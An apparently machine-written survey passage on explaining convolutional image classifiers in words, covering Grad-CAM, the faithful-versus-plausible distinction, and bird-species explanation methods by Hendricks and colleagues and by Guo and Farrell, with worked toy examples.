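# Explaining the visual features of convolutional networks in words after training

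## Feature maps, heatmaps and explanations in words

A convolutional neural network is a program that finds patterns in an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. It is often used for classification, where it takes a photograph and produces a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. The scores come without reasons. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to add reasons by taking a trained image network (the *classifier*), leaving it unchanged, finding the parts of its computation that lie behind a prediction, and describing those parts in words. The resulting sentence might say that the classifier predicted "cardinal" because of a red crest and a thick beak. It is harder to produce a sentence that matches what the classifier computed than one that merely fits the photograph.

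Transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, have replaced convolutional networks in most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). But newer convolutional designs with larger filters and updated training recipes have closed much of the gap, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026). Convolutional networks also tend to do better when training data are scarce, which *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) attributes to their built-in focus on neighbouring pixels. But in *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicted people's fear from a few hundred labelled pictures, pretrained transformers needed less data, though a modern convolutional network was one of the two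 models on track for the lowest error.

### From pixels to class scores

The classifier receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3-by-3 filter on a single grid might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The products cancel to zero over a patch of even brightness but add up to a large number where the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, so this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. The network then replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. The resulting grid is the filter's *feature map*, and its high numbers mark where the pattern occurs. Most papers on labelling the parts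 of a network call a whole filter one *neuron*.

Training sets the filter weights. The filters in each later layer take all the feature maps of the layer below as input, so they respond to patterns of patterns. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical early network, which applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a 224-by-224-pixel image. Pooling, which here keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, then leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. The maps get coarser and more numerous in later layers, and by the end of the fifth there are 256 maps of 6 by 6.

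Zeiler and Fergus fed all 9,216 of those last numbers into further layers. Many later networks instead average each map down to one number:

$$F_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$, and $Z$ is the count of positions. The list of all the $F_k$ is the *feature vector*. The final layer gives every class $c$ its own weight $w^c_k$ for each entry and, leaving aside a constant, adds up:

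$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

This is the *class score*, or logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores for all classes into probabilities that sum to one.

A toy classifier with only two maps makes this concrete:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps average to 1, so the feature vector is (1, 1). If the weights for "cardinal" are 2 and −1, the class score is 2 − 1 = 1. Averaging discards location, so the score would be the same with the 4 in any corner.

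### What the filters respond to

Zeiler and Fergus traced the strongest activations in each feature map back to the pixels that caused them. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edge and colour, and in the third, textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted that network's first 1,056 neurons into families by hand. The first layer consists mostly of detectors for edges and colour contrasts. Detectors for lines and tiny curves appear in the third layer, and by the fourth and fifth there are detectors for small circles, eyes and fur. They admit that many of their families are categories of convenience.

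In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training data had no object labels. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers switched these four off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. So at least some of the neurons that can be named in plain words also contribute to the classification, and any method that explains a prediction by naming neurons depends on this.

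Other neurons don't fit a single label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no feature common to all three, so any short label for the neuron will be wrong some of the time.

A strong response in a feature map does not mean that the classifier relied on that feature. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and watched how the classifier's output changed. The most active map in the top layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel, so an explanation based on that map would have wrongly named the lettering.

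### Grad-CAM

The usual way to measure importance is the gradient: how fast the class score changes when one number inside the network rises slightly. Early *saliency maps* took the gradient at every input pixel, which gives detailed but noisy pictures, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took it at the feature maps instead. Their method, whose name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, first gives each map a weight, the average over all positions of the gradient of the class score:

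$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

In the toy classifier, raising any one number in the first map by a small amount raises that map's average by a quarter as much. The final layer doubles this, so the gradient is 0.5 at every position and $\alpha_1=0.5$. The same reasoning gives $\alpha_2=-0.25$ for the second map. Then:

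$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&2\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap is bright in the top right corner and dark elsewhere. Software stretches the heatmap to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour.

Before the ReLU, the four numbers add up to 1, the class score. The match is exact because only an average and a weighted sum separate the maps from the score. With more layers in between, the gradient varies from position to position, and the averaged weight is an approximation. The ReLU removes negative values, so the finished heatmap doesn't show that the left column counted against "cardinal". Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of a class, and found that without the ReLU the heatmaps sometimes spread beyond that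 class. They worked mainly with the last convolutional layer, which they considered the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, that layer's maps measure 14 by 14.

### What a heatmap leaves out

If the bright corner covers the bird's head, the shape of the beak, the colour of the eye or the crown could each have produced the score. With 14 cells across a 224-pixel photograph, each cell is 16 pixels wide, and on a small bird all three features may fall into one or two cells. A sharper grid would not show which feature was responsible either, because the formula adds the maps together. If the first toy map responded to hooked beaks instead of red crowns but had the same numbers, the heatmap would be the same.

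In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the heatmap finds the cat, but they call it "unclear" why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiply the heatmap by a fine-grained gradient picture, which brings out stripes, pointed ears and eyes. A person still has to look at the result and name the feature, and may pick the wrong one. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned the highlighted features more often and took them to be important. According to the study, such maps may lead people to discount attributes that matter but are not highlighted. These interpretations also assume that the highlighted region is the one the network used, which can be tested.

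### Faithful, plausible, and three different tasks

Heatmaps and the sentences written to go with them are *post-hoc* explanations, produced after training without changing the classifier. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) writes that such explanations are attractive because they make opaque models interpretable without reducing their accuracy. He also warns that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are "misleading but plausible".

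In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which learns to produce convincing text with no guarantee that it matches the model's reasoning. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Because every explanation is a simplification, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and call for measuring faithfulness in degrees. That seems right for sentences in particular. A ten-word explanation of a network with 512 feature maps will omit nearly everything, so the fair test is whether the features it names were among those that mattered to the decision.

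An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "western grebe" and the explanation mentions the bird's red eye. A birdwatcher would find this convincing, because the eye is visible in the photograph and the species does have red eyes. The explanation is still unfaithful if the classifier's score came from the water around the bird.

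Three tasks are often confused. *Describing an image* does not require a classifier. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, point out that "a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water" is a fair description of a grebe but could equally describe a Laysan albatross. *Describing a neuron* means stating what it responds to across many images, independent of any particular prediction. *Explaining a prediction* means finding what raised a specific class score for a specific photograph. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, divide this last task into three questions: why (which neurons were responsible), what (which patterns they detect) and where (in which part of the image they were active). They consider image captions plausible but unfaithful when used as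 explanations.

A label that describes a neuron well may not explain a classifier's decision. The label "cat faces" is right for the neuron from *Zoom In* on many images, but it makes no sense as an explanation of why a classifier recognised a sports car.

### The birds dataset and its sentences

Much of the work on explaining classifiers in words uses photographs of birds. The standard collection is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). Its 11,788 images of 200 species are labelled with the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colours. Birds suit the purpose because they share body parts, so the species differ in details that a person can name. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to experts. The first baseline on uncropped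 images was 10.3% accurate; the convolutional classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used five years later reached 84%. Caltech warns that the images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which most such classifiers are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of its test images.

Reed, Akata and colleagues later paid online workers to write the sentences, ten for each image, as described in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016). Hendricks and colleagues, who used the collection the same year, give the number as five. Each sentence had to have at least ten words and describe only the bird's appearance. The workers were not told the species, and the instructions asked them not to name it even if they knew it.

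These sentences describe birds, and Hendricks and colleagues stress that they were not collected to explain classifications. "A white bird with grey wings", for example, is a valid description but fits several species. A network they trained to predict the species from a sentence alone was right for 22% of new sentences. That is far above chance for 200 species, but it means that many sentences lack the detail that distinguishes a species, or at least that this network could not detect it.

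The instructions also told workers to leave out the background and anything the bird was doing. A method that takes its vocabulary from these sentences will therefore rarely produce the word "water", even if the classifier relies on the lake to recognise grebes.

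## Captions conditioned on the predicted class: Hendricks and colleagues, 2016

The earliest of these methods is a captioning network that also takes the classifier's predicted class as input. Hendricks and colleagues introduced it in 2016 and believed it was the first deep network to justify a visual classification in sentences. They did not intend those sentences to describe what goes on inside the classifier.

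Hendricks and colleagues distinguish *introspection*, which explains how a model reached its output, from *justification*, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, and "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is justification. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. Outside vision research, Biran and McKeown found some evidence for this in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, where justifications written for non-experts helped people judge whether a prediction was accurate.

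A justification in this sense must be true of the photograph and mention something that sets the species apart. A plain caption may not distinguish the species, like the grebe caption that also fits an albatross. A definition of the species may not match the photograph, since the bird may be facing away or lack the usual marking. A justification can meet both requirements without describing how the classifier reached its prediction.

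### From a bird classifier to a sentence

The method takes the 8,192 numbers that enter the final layer of the CUB classifier with 84% accuracy. These correspond to the feature vector, except that this classifier's pooling combines pairs of feature maps, so no number belongs to a single map.

Two stacked LSTMs turn the image features and the predicted class into words. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. At each step, the lower LSTM receives the previous word. The upper LSTM receives the image features, the predicted class and the lower LSTM's output, and produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The program draws the next word from these probabilities and repeats the step until it draws an end marker.

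The generator receives the class as a list of numbers that summarizes how people usually describe that species. To compute it, Hendricks and colleagues trained a captioning LSTM and averaged its internal state over the sentences for each species. This input helps when the image is ambiguous. For example, if a red patch could be an eye or an eyebrow, the class indicates which is more likely. But the caption can also include a typical feature of the species when there is no evidence of it in the photograph.

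Training combines two objectives. The *relevance loss* is the usual one for captioning:

$$L_R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t},I,C)$$

Here the $w$ are the words of a human-written sentence, $I$ is the image, $C$ is the class and $N$ is the number of examples in a training batch. The loss is low when the generator gives a high probability to each word that the person wrote, given the words before it. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimising the loss requires one.)

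The *discriminative loss* is there to make the sentence specific to a species, which is a property of the whole sentence. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird. So the generator first writes a complete sentence $\tilde w$. Their sentence classifier, the network that predicts a species from text alone, then receives this sentence. The reward is the probability that it gives to the correct species:

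$$R_D(\tilde w)=p(C\mid\tilde w)$$

Training minimises $L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)]$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two objectives and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sentences that the generator might write. Drawing a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so the reward has no gradient that could pass back through it to the generator's weights $W$. REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem with an identity:

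$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains only the reward multiplied by the gradient of the sentence's own probability, and that gradient exists. Suppose the generator writes "a red bird with black cheeks" for a cardinal, and the sentence classifier gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.6. For "a small bird with a beak", the probability might be 0.02. The update that makes the first sentence more likely would then get thirty times the weight of the update for the second.

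The sentence classifier is wrong about most human sentences, but it can recognise a distinctive one. It gave "red-winged blackbird" a probability of 0.99 for a sentence that mentions a small red and yellow portion in the wing. The correct species used in the reward comes from the dataset, not from the image classifier. The generator gets only the image classifier's features and predicted label, not the final-layer weights, which determine how much each feature raised the class score.

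### Five versions compared

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full model with four reduced versions. METEOR measures how well the words of a generated sentence match those of the human sentences for the same photograph, counting synonyms as matches. CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. For the class rank, they ranked all 200 species by how closely their human sentences matched each generated sentence and recorded the rank of the correct species, where 1 is perfect. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 images from best (1) to worst (5).

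| Version | Image | Class | Discriminative loss | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
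| Full model | yes | yes | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model is best on every measure. But the definition model does surprisingly well for a model that never receives the photograph and produces the same sentence for every bird of a species. It beats plain description throughout, and the bird watchers ranked it second. When Hendricks and colleagues added the discriminative loss to it, its CIDEr score rose to 51.7. The full model scores 56.7, so the photograph adds only five points.

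The bird watchers' preference was also mild. Their average rank of 2.78 for the full model is only slightly better than the 3 that random ordering would give. They put the explanation-discriminative version last, although it had beaten plain description on all the automatic measures. In another test, five online workers chose which of two photographs a sentence referred to. At least four of them chose correctly for 56% of 200 images given the full model's sentence and for 52% given a plain description, a difference of eight images.

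The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of the full model's sentences. Hendricks and colleagues don't consider this a fair measure, because they had trained the generator to raise this figure. Still, the figure for sentences written by people was only 22%, which suggests that the generated sentences are closer to a standard description of the species than human descriptions are. All of these tests compare the sentences with human descriptions or people's judgements about birds, not with the image classifier's computation.

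### Typical features that are not in the photograph

One of the paper's experiments shows how strongly the class input can influence the wording. Hendricks and colleagues took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and generated sentences for each under all three labels. Under the label for the painted bunting, a brightly coloured species, the sentence for the oriole was "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", word for word the same as the sentence for the bunting itself. The sentence for the cliff swallow described a red belly and a blue head. They acknowledge that these colours are not in the photographs, but note that red and yellow are close to the oriole's real yellow-orange, so the image had some influence.

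The image had more influence on the full model's captions in other examples. The definition model's caption for every downy woodpecker mentions a red spot on the head, while the full model's captions mentioned the spot for a bird that had one and omitted it for a bird that didn't.

The same thing can happen with the correct label. *FLEX* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2019) shows two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows in different poses. The 2016 model explained both with "a small brown bird with black streaks on its crown", but the streaks are visible in only one. Wickramanayake and colleagues attribute such errors to conditioning directly on the class label. The wording is typical of the species, so a reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt it.

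Wrong predictions pose a related problem. When the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the generator produced "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". Hendricks and colleagues consider this description relevant to the image and note that it shares much with the definition of a cactus wren. It might help someone see why the two birds could be confused. But it is also a fluent justification for a wrong answer, and nothing in the training tied it to the features that misled the classifier.

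The objection is therefore that the sentence may name a feature that is absent from the photograph, or one that is present but that the classifier did not use. Two papers from 2018 mainly address the first problem.

### Checking each phrase against the image

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) concede that a generator may learn to mention whatever is common in a class "without even looking at the image". To address this, they add a *phrase critic*, a second network that checks the sentences after the 2016 model has written them.

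The 2016 model first produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. Grammatical rules extract the phrases that describe a feature, such as "red beak" or "black face". For each phrase, an existing *grounding model* finds the best-matching region of the photograph and scores the match. It was trained on the labelled regions of Visual Genome, a large collection of everyday photographs. These scores are hard to compare across body parts. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The critic therefore uses the phrases, regions and scores together to produce one relevance score for each sentence.

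To train the critic, the researchers needed sentences that were wrong in small ways. They made ten for each image by changing attributes in a true sentence, for example "red head" to "black head" or "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". The loss for each pair is

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max(0,\;S^{n}-S^{p}+1)$$

where $S^{p}$ is the score of the true sentence and $S^{n}$ that of the altered one. The loss reaches zero once the true sentence leads by at least one point. To choose an explanation, the program discards candidates that the 2016 model considers too improbable as sentences and keeps the one with the highest relevance score. Without the filter, a sentence that mentioned a long neck twice could win.

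Online workers then judged the results on 2,000 test images. Every phrase was correct in 61.97% of the sentences chosen by the critic, compared with 52.10% when the program chose the most probable candidate. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) Choosing by the raw grounding scores gave 49.85%, worse than no check, so the critic's improvement seems to come from its training on altered sentences. For a pigeon guillemot, a black seabird, the critic replaced a sentence about an orange beak with one about red webbed feet.

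More than a third of the sentences the critic chose still contained an error. In one photograph, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence described the beak as red. The critic did better on a separate task with captions of everyday scenes, where it distinguished correct captions from ones with a single wrong word 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier system.

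The critic can also be used to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. It takes phrases typical of that species and picks the one that fits the photograph worst. For example, a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant "because it does not have a long flat ...". This is only a guess about how the classifier works, because neither the critic nor the grounding model has access to the classifier's activations or gradients. Hendricks and colleagues describe their aim as rationalisation rather than introspection. Their 2021 paper, *Generating visual explanations with natural language*, keeps the same two requirements and combines the sentence generator and the critic in one system.

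### Human explanations and a second attention map

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, changed the training sentences instead. Because the CUB sentences describe birds, the researchers collected two datasets in which people give reasons. For ACT-X, workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because.." three times for each of 18,030 photographs, which covered 397 activities. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about images, such as "Is this a healthy meal?". For some images in both datasets, workers also outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

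Their model divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid and uses *attention*, which gives each cell a weight $\alpha_{nm}$ such that all the weights sum to one. It then adds up the cells' features $f_{nm}$ in proportion:

$$\sum_{n,m}\alpha_{nm}\,f_{nm}$$

Cells with weights near zero contribute almost nothing. The model computes two attention maps and uses the first to produce the answer. The second depends on the image, the question and the answer, and it feeds an LSTM that writes the explanation. This second map also appears as a picture alongside the explanation to point out the evidence.

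Judges rated 38.2% of the activity explanations from Park and colleagues' model as equal to or better than human ones, compared with 17.4% for the 2016 model. This result required both training on explanations and the second attention map. The figure was 22.9% when Park and colleagues trained their model on descriptions instead, and 21.4% when they trained it on explanations but removed the second attention map.

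They also showed people the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and asked them to guess whether the model had answered correctly. For activities, people were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% without an explanation. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the model writes each explanation to fit its own answer. People can tell from an explanation about a vacuum cleaner that the model answered "vacuuming", whatever led to that answer.

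The attention maps provide more direct evidence. Park and colleagues ranked the cells of each map by weight and correlated them with the regions people had outlined. For activities, the correlation was 0.39 for the explanation's map and 0.01 for the answer's map. They present this as an improvement in pointing, and it is one if the goal is to point where a person would. But it also means the reader sees different regions from the ones the model weighted when it chose the activity. The gap was smaller for questions about images, at 0.34 and 0.22.

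Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) are more explicit about this in *Attentive Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, which displays both maps side by side. In one example, the model attended to the skis and the legs when it answered "skiing", but to other parts of the scene when it explained that answer. They conclude that a model "need not attend to the same evidence" when it decides and when it justifies, and that the text may not reflect the decision process. They also found that 29.7% of the generated explanations for VQA-X were exact copies of training sentences, compared with fewer than 1% for ACT-X.

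### Visible but unused

Even a perfect phrase critic would not answer the second part of the objection. Wickramanayake and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cardinal, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.96. People recognise the species by its black cheek patch. Covering the patch lowered the probability to 0.77, but covering the crown lowered it to 0.67. Both features are visible, and a grounding model could find both, but the classifier depended more on the crown. These numbers are only a rough guide to what the classifier used, because they come from a single image and a covered patch looks unusual on a bird, but they do come from the classifier, whereas nothing in the critic's score does.

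Collecting more human explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because the people who write them have no access to the classifier. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for classifiers that take both images and text, reports that simply fine-tuning a language model on human explanations, including those in VQA-X, gives poor faithfulness. It therefore adds a copy of the classifier that has to reproduce the original prediction from the explanation. *WeNLEX* (2026), which explains chest X-ray classifiers, has a similar requirement. Its target is the classifier's own prediction for a diagnosis, even when that prediction is wrong, whereas the 2016 reward used the correct species.

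That change makes the sentence depend on the classifier's output, but not necessarily on the image features that produced it. "A red bird with a crest and a black face" is enough to recover the prediction "cardinal", whether the score came from the crest, the face or the branch the bird was sitting on.

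## Phrase probabilities for each filter: Guo and colleagues, 2018

In *Semantic Network Interpretation*, Guo and Farrell (2018) calculate which caption phrases tend to go with each filter in the classifier's last convolutional layer. They then take the filters that contributed most to a prediction and put their phrases into a fixed sentence template, instead of using a trained sentence generator. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine Grained Textual Summarization*, and Guo and Farrell (2022) published the final version at a computer vision workshop.

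Guo and colleagues describe the 2016 model of Hendricks and colleagues as essentially a captioner, whose sentences depend only implicitly on the classifier's feature maps. They also argue that adding a second network adds uncertainty about what the first one learned.

### Which phrases go with a filter

The vocabulary comes from the CUB captions. A program tags each word's part of speech and keeps adjective-noun pairs, such as "orange beak", which gives 9,649 phrases. Guo and Farrell used the captions rather than the 312 attributes supplied with CUB. They found the captions more varied and detailed, but concede that the attributes may be more accurate. Keeping only these pairs loses some information. In one sample caption from Reed and colleagues, a bird's "brown tail sticks up", but the program would keep only "brown tail". Different wordings also count as different phrases, so the same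 evidence is split between "red crown" and "reddish crown".

No dataset pairs filters with phrases, so the images have to connect them. Each image passes its activation on equally to all the phrases in its captions, and a phrase collects these amounts over the whole dataset:

$$p(t\mid f_k)\;\propto\;\text{TF-IDF}(t)\sum_{x\,:\,t\in x}F_k(x)$$

Here $t$ is a phrase, $f_k$ is a filter, and $F_k(x)$ is the average of that filter's feature map for image $x$. The sum covers every image with $t$ in its captions. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. (The paper prints a product in the final formula, but its derivation uses a sum at one point. A product would drop to zero as soon as one image with the phrase failed to activate the filter.)

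Suppose there are only three images:

| Image | Activation of the filter | Phrases in the captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yellow head, black wing |
| 2 | 3 | yellow head, white belly |
| 3 | 0 | short beak, black wing |

If the TF-IDF factor is the same for every phrase, "yellow head" scores 5 + 3 = 8, "black wing" 5, "white belly" 3 and "short beak" 0. Dividing by the total of 16 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 and 0. The first image alone could not show whether the filter responds to the head or the wing. The second image also activates the filter but shares only the yellow head with the first, so "yellow head" gets the highest probability. Guo and Farrell call this the "joint consensus" of the images.

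The TF-IDF factor reduces the weight of uninformative phrases. TF (term frequency) counts how often a phrase occurs in the captions of one image. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the logarithm of the total number of caption files, one per image, divided by the number that contain the phrase. If the captions of images 1 and 2 also contained "small bird", this phrase would tie with "yellow head" at 8. Suppose that half of all caption files contain "small bird" and only one in twenty contains "yellow head". The IDF values are then $\ln 2\approx0.7$ and $\ln 20\approx3.0$, and the weighted totals are about 5.5 and 24.

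Guo and Farrell present the calculation as Bayesian inference, with TF-IDF as the prior probability of a phrase. A prior would normally be higher for common phrases, but this one is higher for rare phrases. It seems safer to read the results as scores for ranking phrases than as probabilities.

### From filters to "because it has"

To explain a prediction, the method needs to know how much each filter mattered. Guo and Farrell use the product $F_k(x)\,w^c_k$, the filter's activation times its final-layer weight for class $c$. This is exactly the amount that the filter adds to the class score. Each phrase then gets a total over all filters:

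$$p(t\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\sum_k p(t\mid f_k)\,F_k(x)\,w^c_k$$

The paper again prints a product, although it describes the step as marginalising, which means summing. A filter with a negative weight counts against the class, so the terms can be probabilities only where the weights are positive. The top phrases go into a template that names the class and then lists them after the words "because it has".

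This ties the sentence to the classifier much more closely than the 2016 method did. Changing the final-layer weights could change the phrases even if the photograph and the predicted species stayed the same.

Summing over filters is also meant to resolve the ambiguity of single filters. ResNet-50, the classifier in most of the examples, has 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer, but there are 9,649 phrases, so each phrase cannot have its own filter. Guo and Farrell expect one filter to represent several concepts and several filters to share a concept. Suppose one filter gives equal probability to "yellow head" and "black wing", and another to "yellow head" and "white belly". If both filters add the same amount to the class score, "yellow head" gets twice the total of either other phrase.

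But this only works when the filters are ambiguous in different ways, and they all get their phrases from the same captions. If yellow heads and black wings nearly always occur on the same birds, every filter that scores one phrase highly will also score the other highly, and adding more filters will not separate them.

Guo and Farrell compare the predicted species with the correct one by applying the second formula to the same photograph once for each. The activations and the filters' phrases stay the same, so any difference between the two resulting sentences comes from the final-layer weights. In one case, the classifier mistook a tree sparrow for a chipping sparrow. Both sentences mentioned a white breast, a short beak and a brown and red crown, but the one for the chipping sparrow had "long tail" where the other had "black throat". Guo and Farrell conclude that the classifier wrongly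 treated a long tail as a distinguishing feature.

### Ignoring where the filter responded

The calculation uses only the average of each feature map, which discards location. If a filter responds to a bird's head in an image, the phrases "yellow head" and "black wing" get equal credit from that image. Guo and Farrell acknowledge that phrases about the head, beak or eyes should get more credit here than phrases about wings or feet, but they argue that the approximation works well in practice because the consensus over many images favours the right phrases.

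The simplification saves a lot of labelling because the method needs only captions for whole images. Network Dissection, an earlier method for naming neurons, needs images in which people have outlined every object and part. But the simplification also makes at least two kinds of error possible.

The first comes from features that occur together. If image 2 in the example had also shown a black wing, "black wing" would have tied with "yellow head" at 8. CUB has about 59 photographs of each species, and birds of one species tend to share their markings. A filter that responds mainly to one species may therefore end up with phrases about the whole bird, even if it detects only one part.

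The second comes from features that the captions leave out, such as the background. A filter that responds to water would still get phrases, perhaps "webbed feet" or "long neck", because the formula always divides the full probability among the available phrases. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers cropped the photographs to the bird to reduce this problem, but a rectangular crop still contains some background.

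Guo and Farrell suggest giving more credit to phrases about the body part that the feature map highlights, which would require labels for the parts. A later method, FALCON, avoids the extra labels. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating descriptions of neurons, explains that FALCON uses Grad-CAM to crop the most strongly activating images to the highlighted regions before looking for matching captions. It then removes concepts that also match the least activating images.

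Even the right region may not show which property a filter responds to, since one patch of feathers has both a colour and a texture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied this problem in newer image networks, using features from sparse autoencoders rather than convolutional filters. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a representation down into many components, few of them active at once. A language model received a description of a feature, based on the images that activated it most, and had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. On CUB it was right 59.0% of the time for one of the networks, where guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet, which has more varied classes, the figure was 74.1%. The test was hard because the paired images were deliberately similar, but the results suggest that such descriptions are least reliable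 for fine differences between birds.

Gu and colleagues also found that images with low activation help. When the language model received the top images instead of a description, it was right 64.3% of the time on CUB, and this rose to 70.3% when they added images that hardly activated the feature. The formula in *Semantic Network Interpretation* does not use such evidence. In the three-image example, the third bird has a black wing and an activation of zero, which suggests that the filter does not respond to black wings, but the image leaves the total for "black wing" unchanged.

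### An advantage for common phrases

For the same reason, a phrase can score well just because many captions contain it. Consider a useless filter with an activation of 1 for every image. If $D$ of the $N$ caption files contain a phrase, each of them once, its score is

$$D\,\ln\frac{N}{D}$$

This is highest when $D=N/e$, or about 37% of the files. Below that level, a more common phrase always beats a rarer one. TF-IDF therefore holds back phrases like "small bird" that occur nearly everywhere, but among ordinary phrases the common ones still have an advantage. (FLEX, a year later, used a measure of co-occurrence called the Dice score, which takes account of how common a word is overall.)

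This may explain one of Guo and Farrell's results. They counted how many filters had each phrase among their top ten. "Black crown" came first with 179 filters, followed by "long neck" with 149. But "black crown" is also the most frequent phrase in the captions. Many of these filters may really respond to black crowns, but weakly selective filters would tend to produce the same ranking.

### Debugging, localisation and retrieval

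The main evidence in the earlier version consists of examples from a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of just over 81% on CUB. Besides the two sparrows, there are two more debugging cases. In one, the classifier mistook a seaside sparrow for a blue grosbeak, and the sentence mentioned a blue head. Guo and Farrell think the poor quality of the photograph activated filters for blue heads and crowns. In the other, the classifier predicted "yellow warbler" for a bird labelled as a yellow-bellied flycatcher, and the sentence mentioned a yellow crown and head. A bird expert agreed with the classifier. The label was wrong, as are roughly 4% of the labels in CUB.

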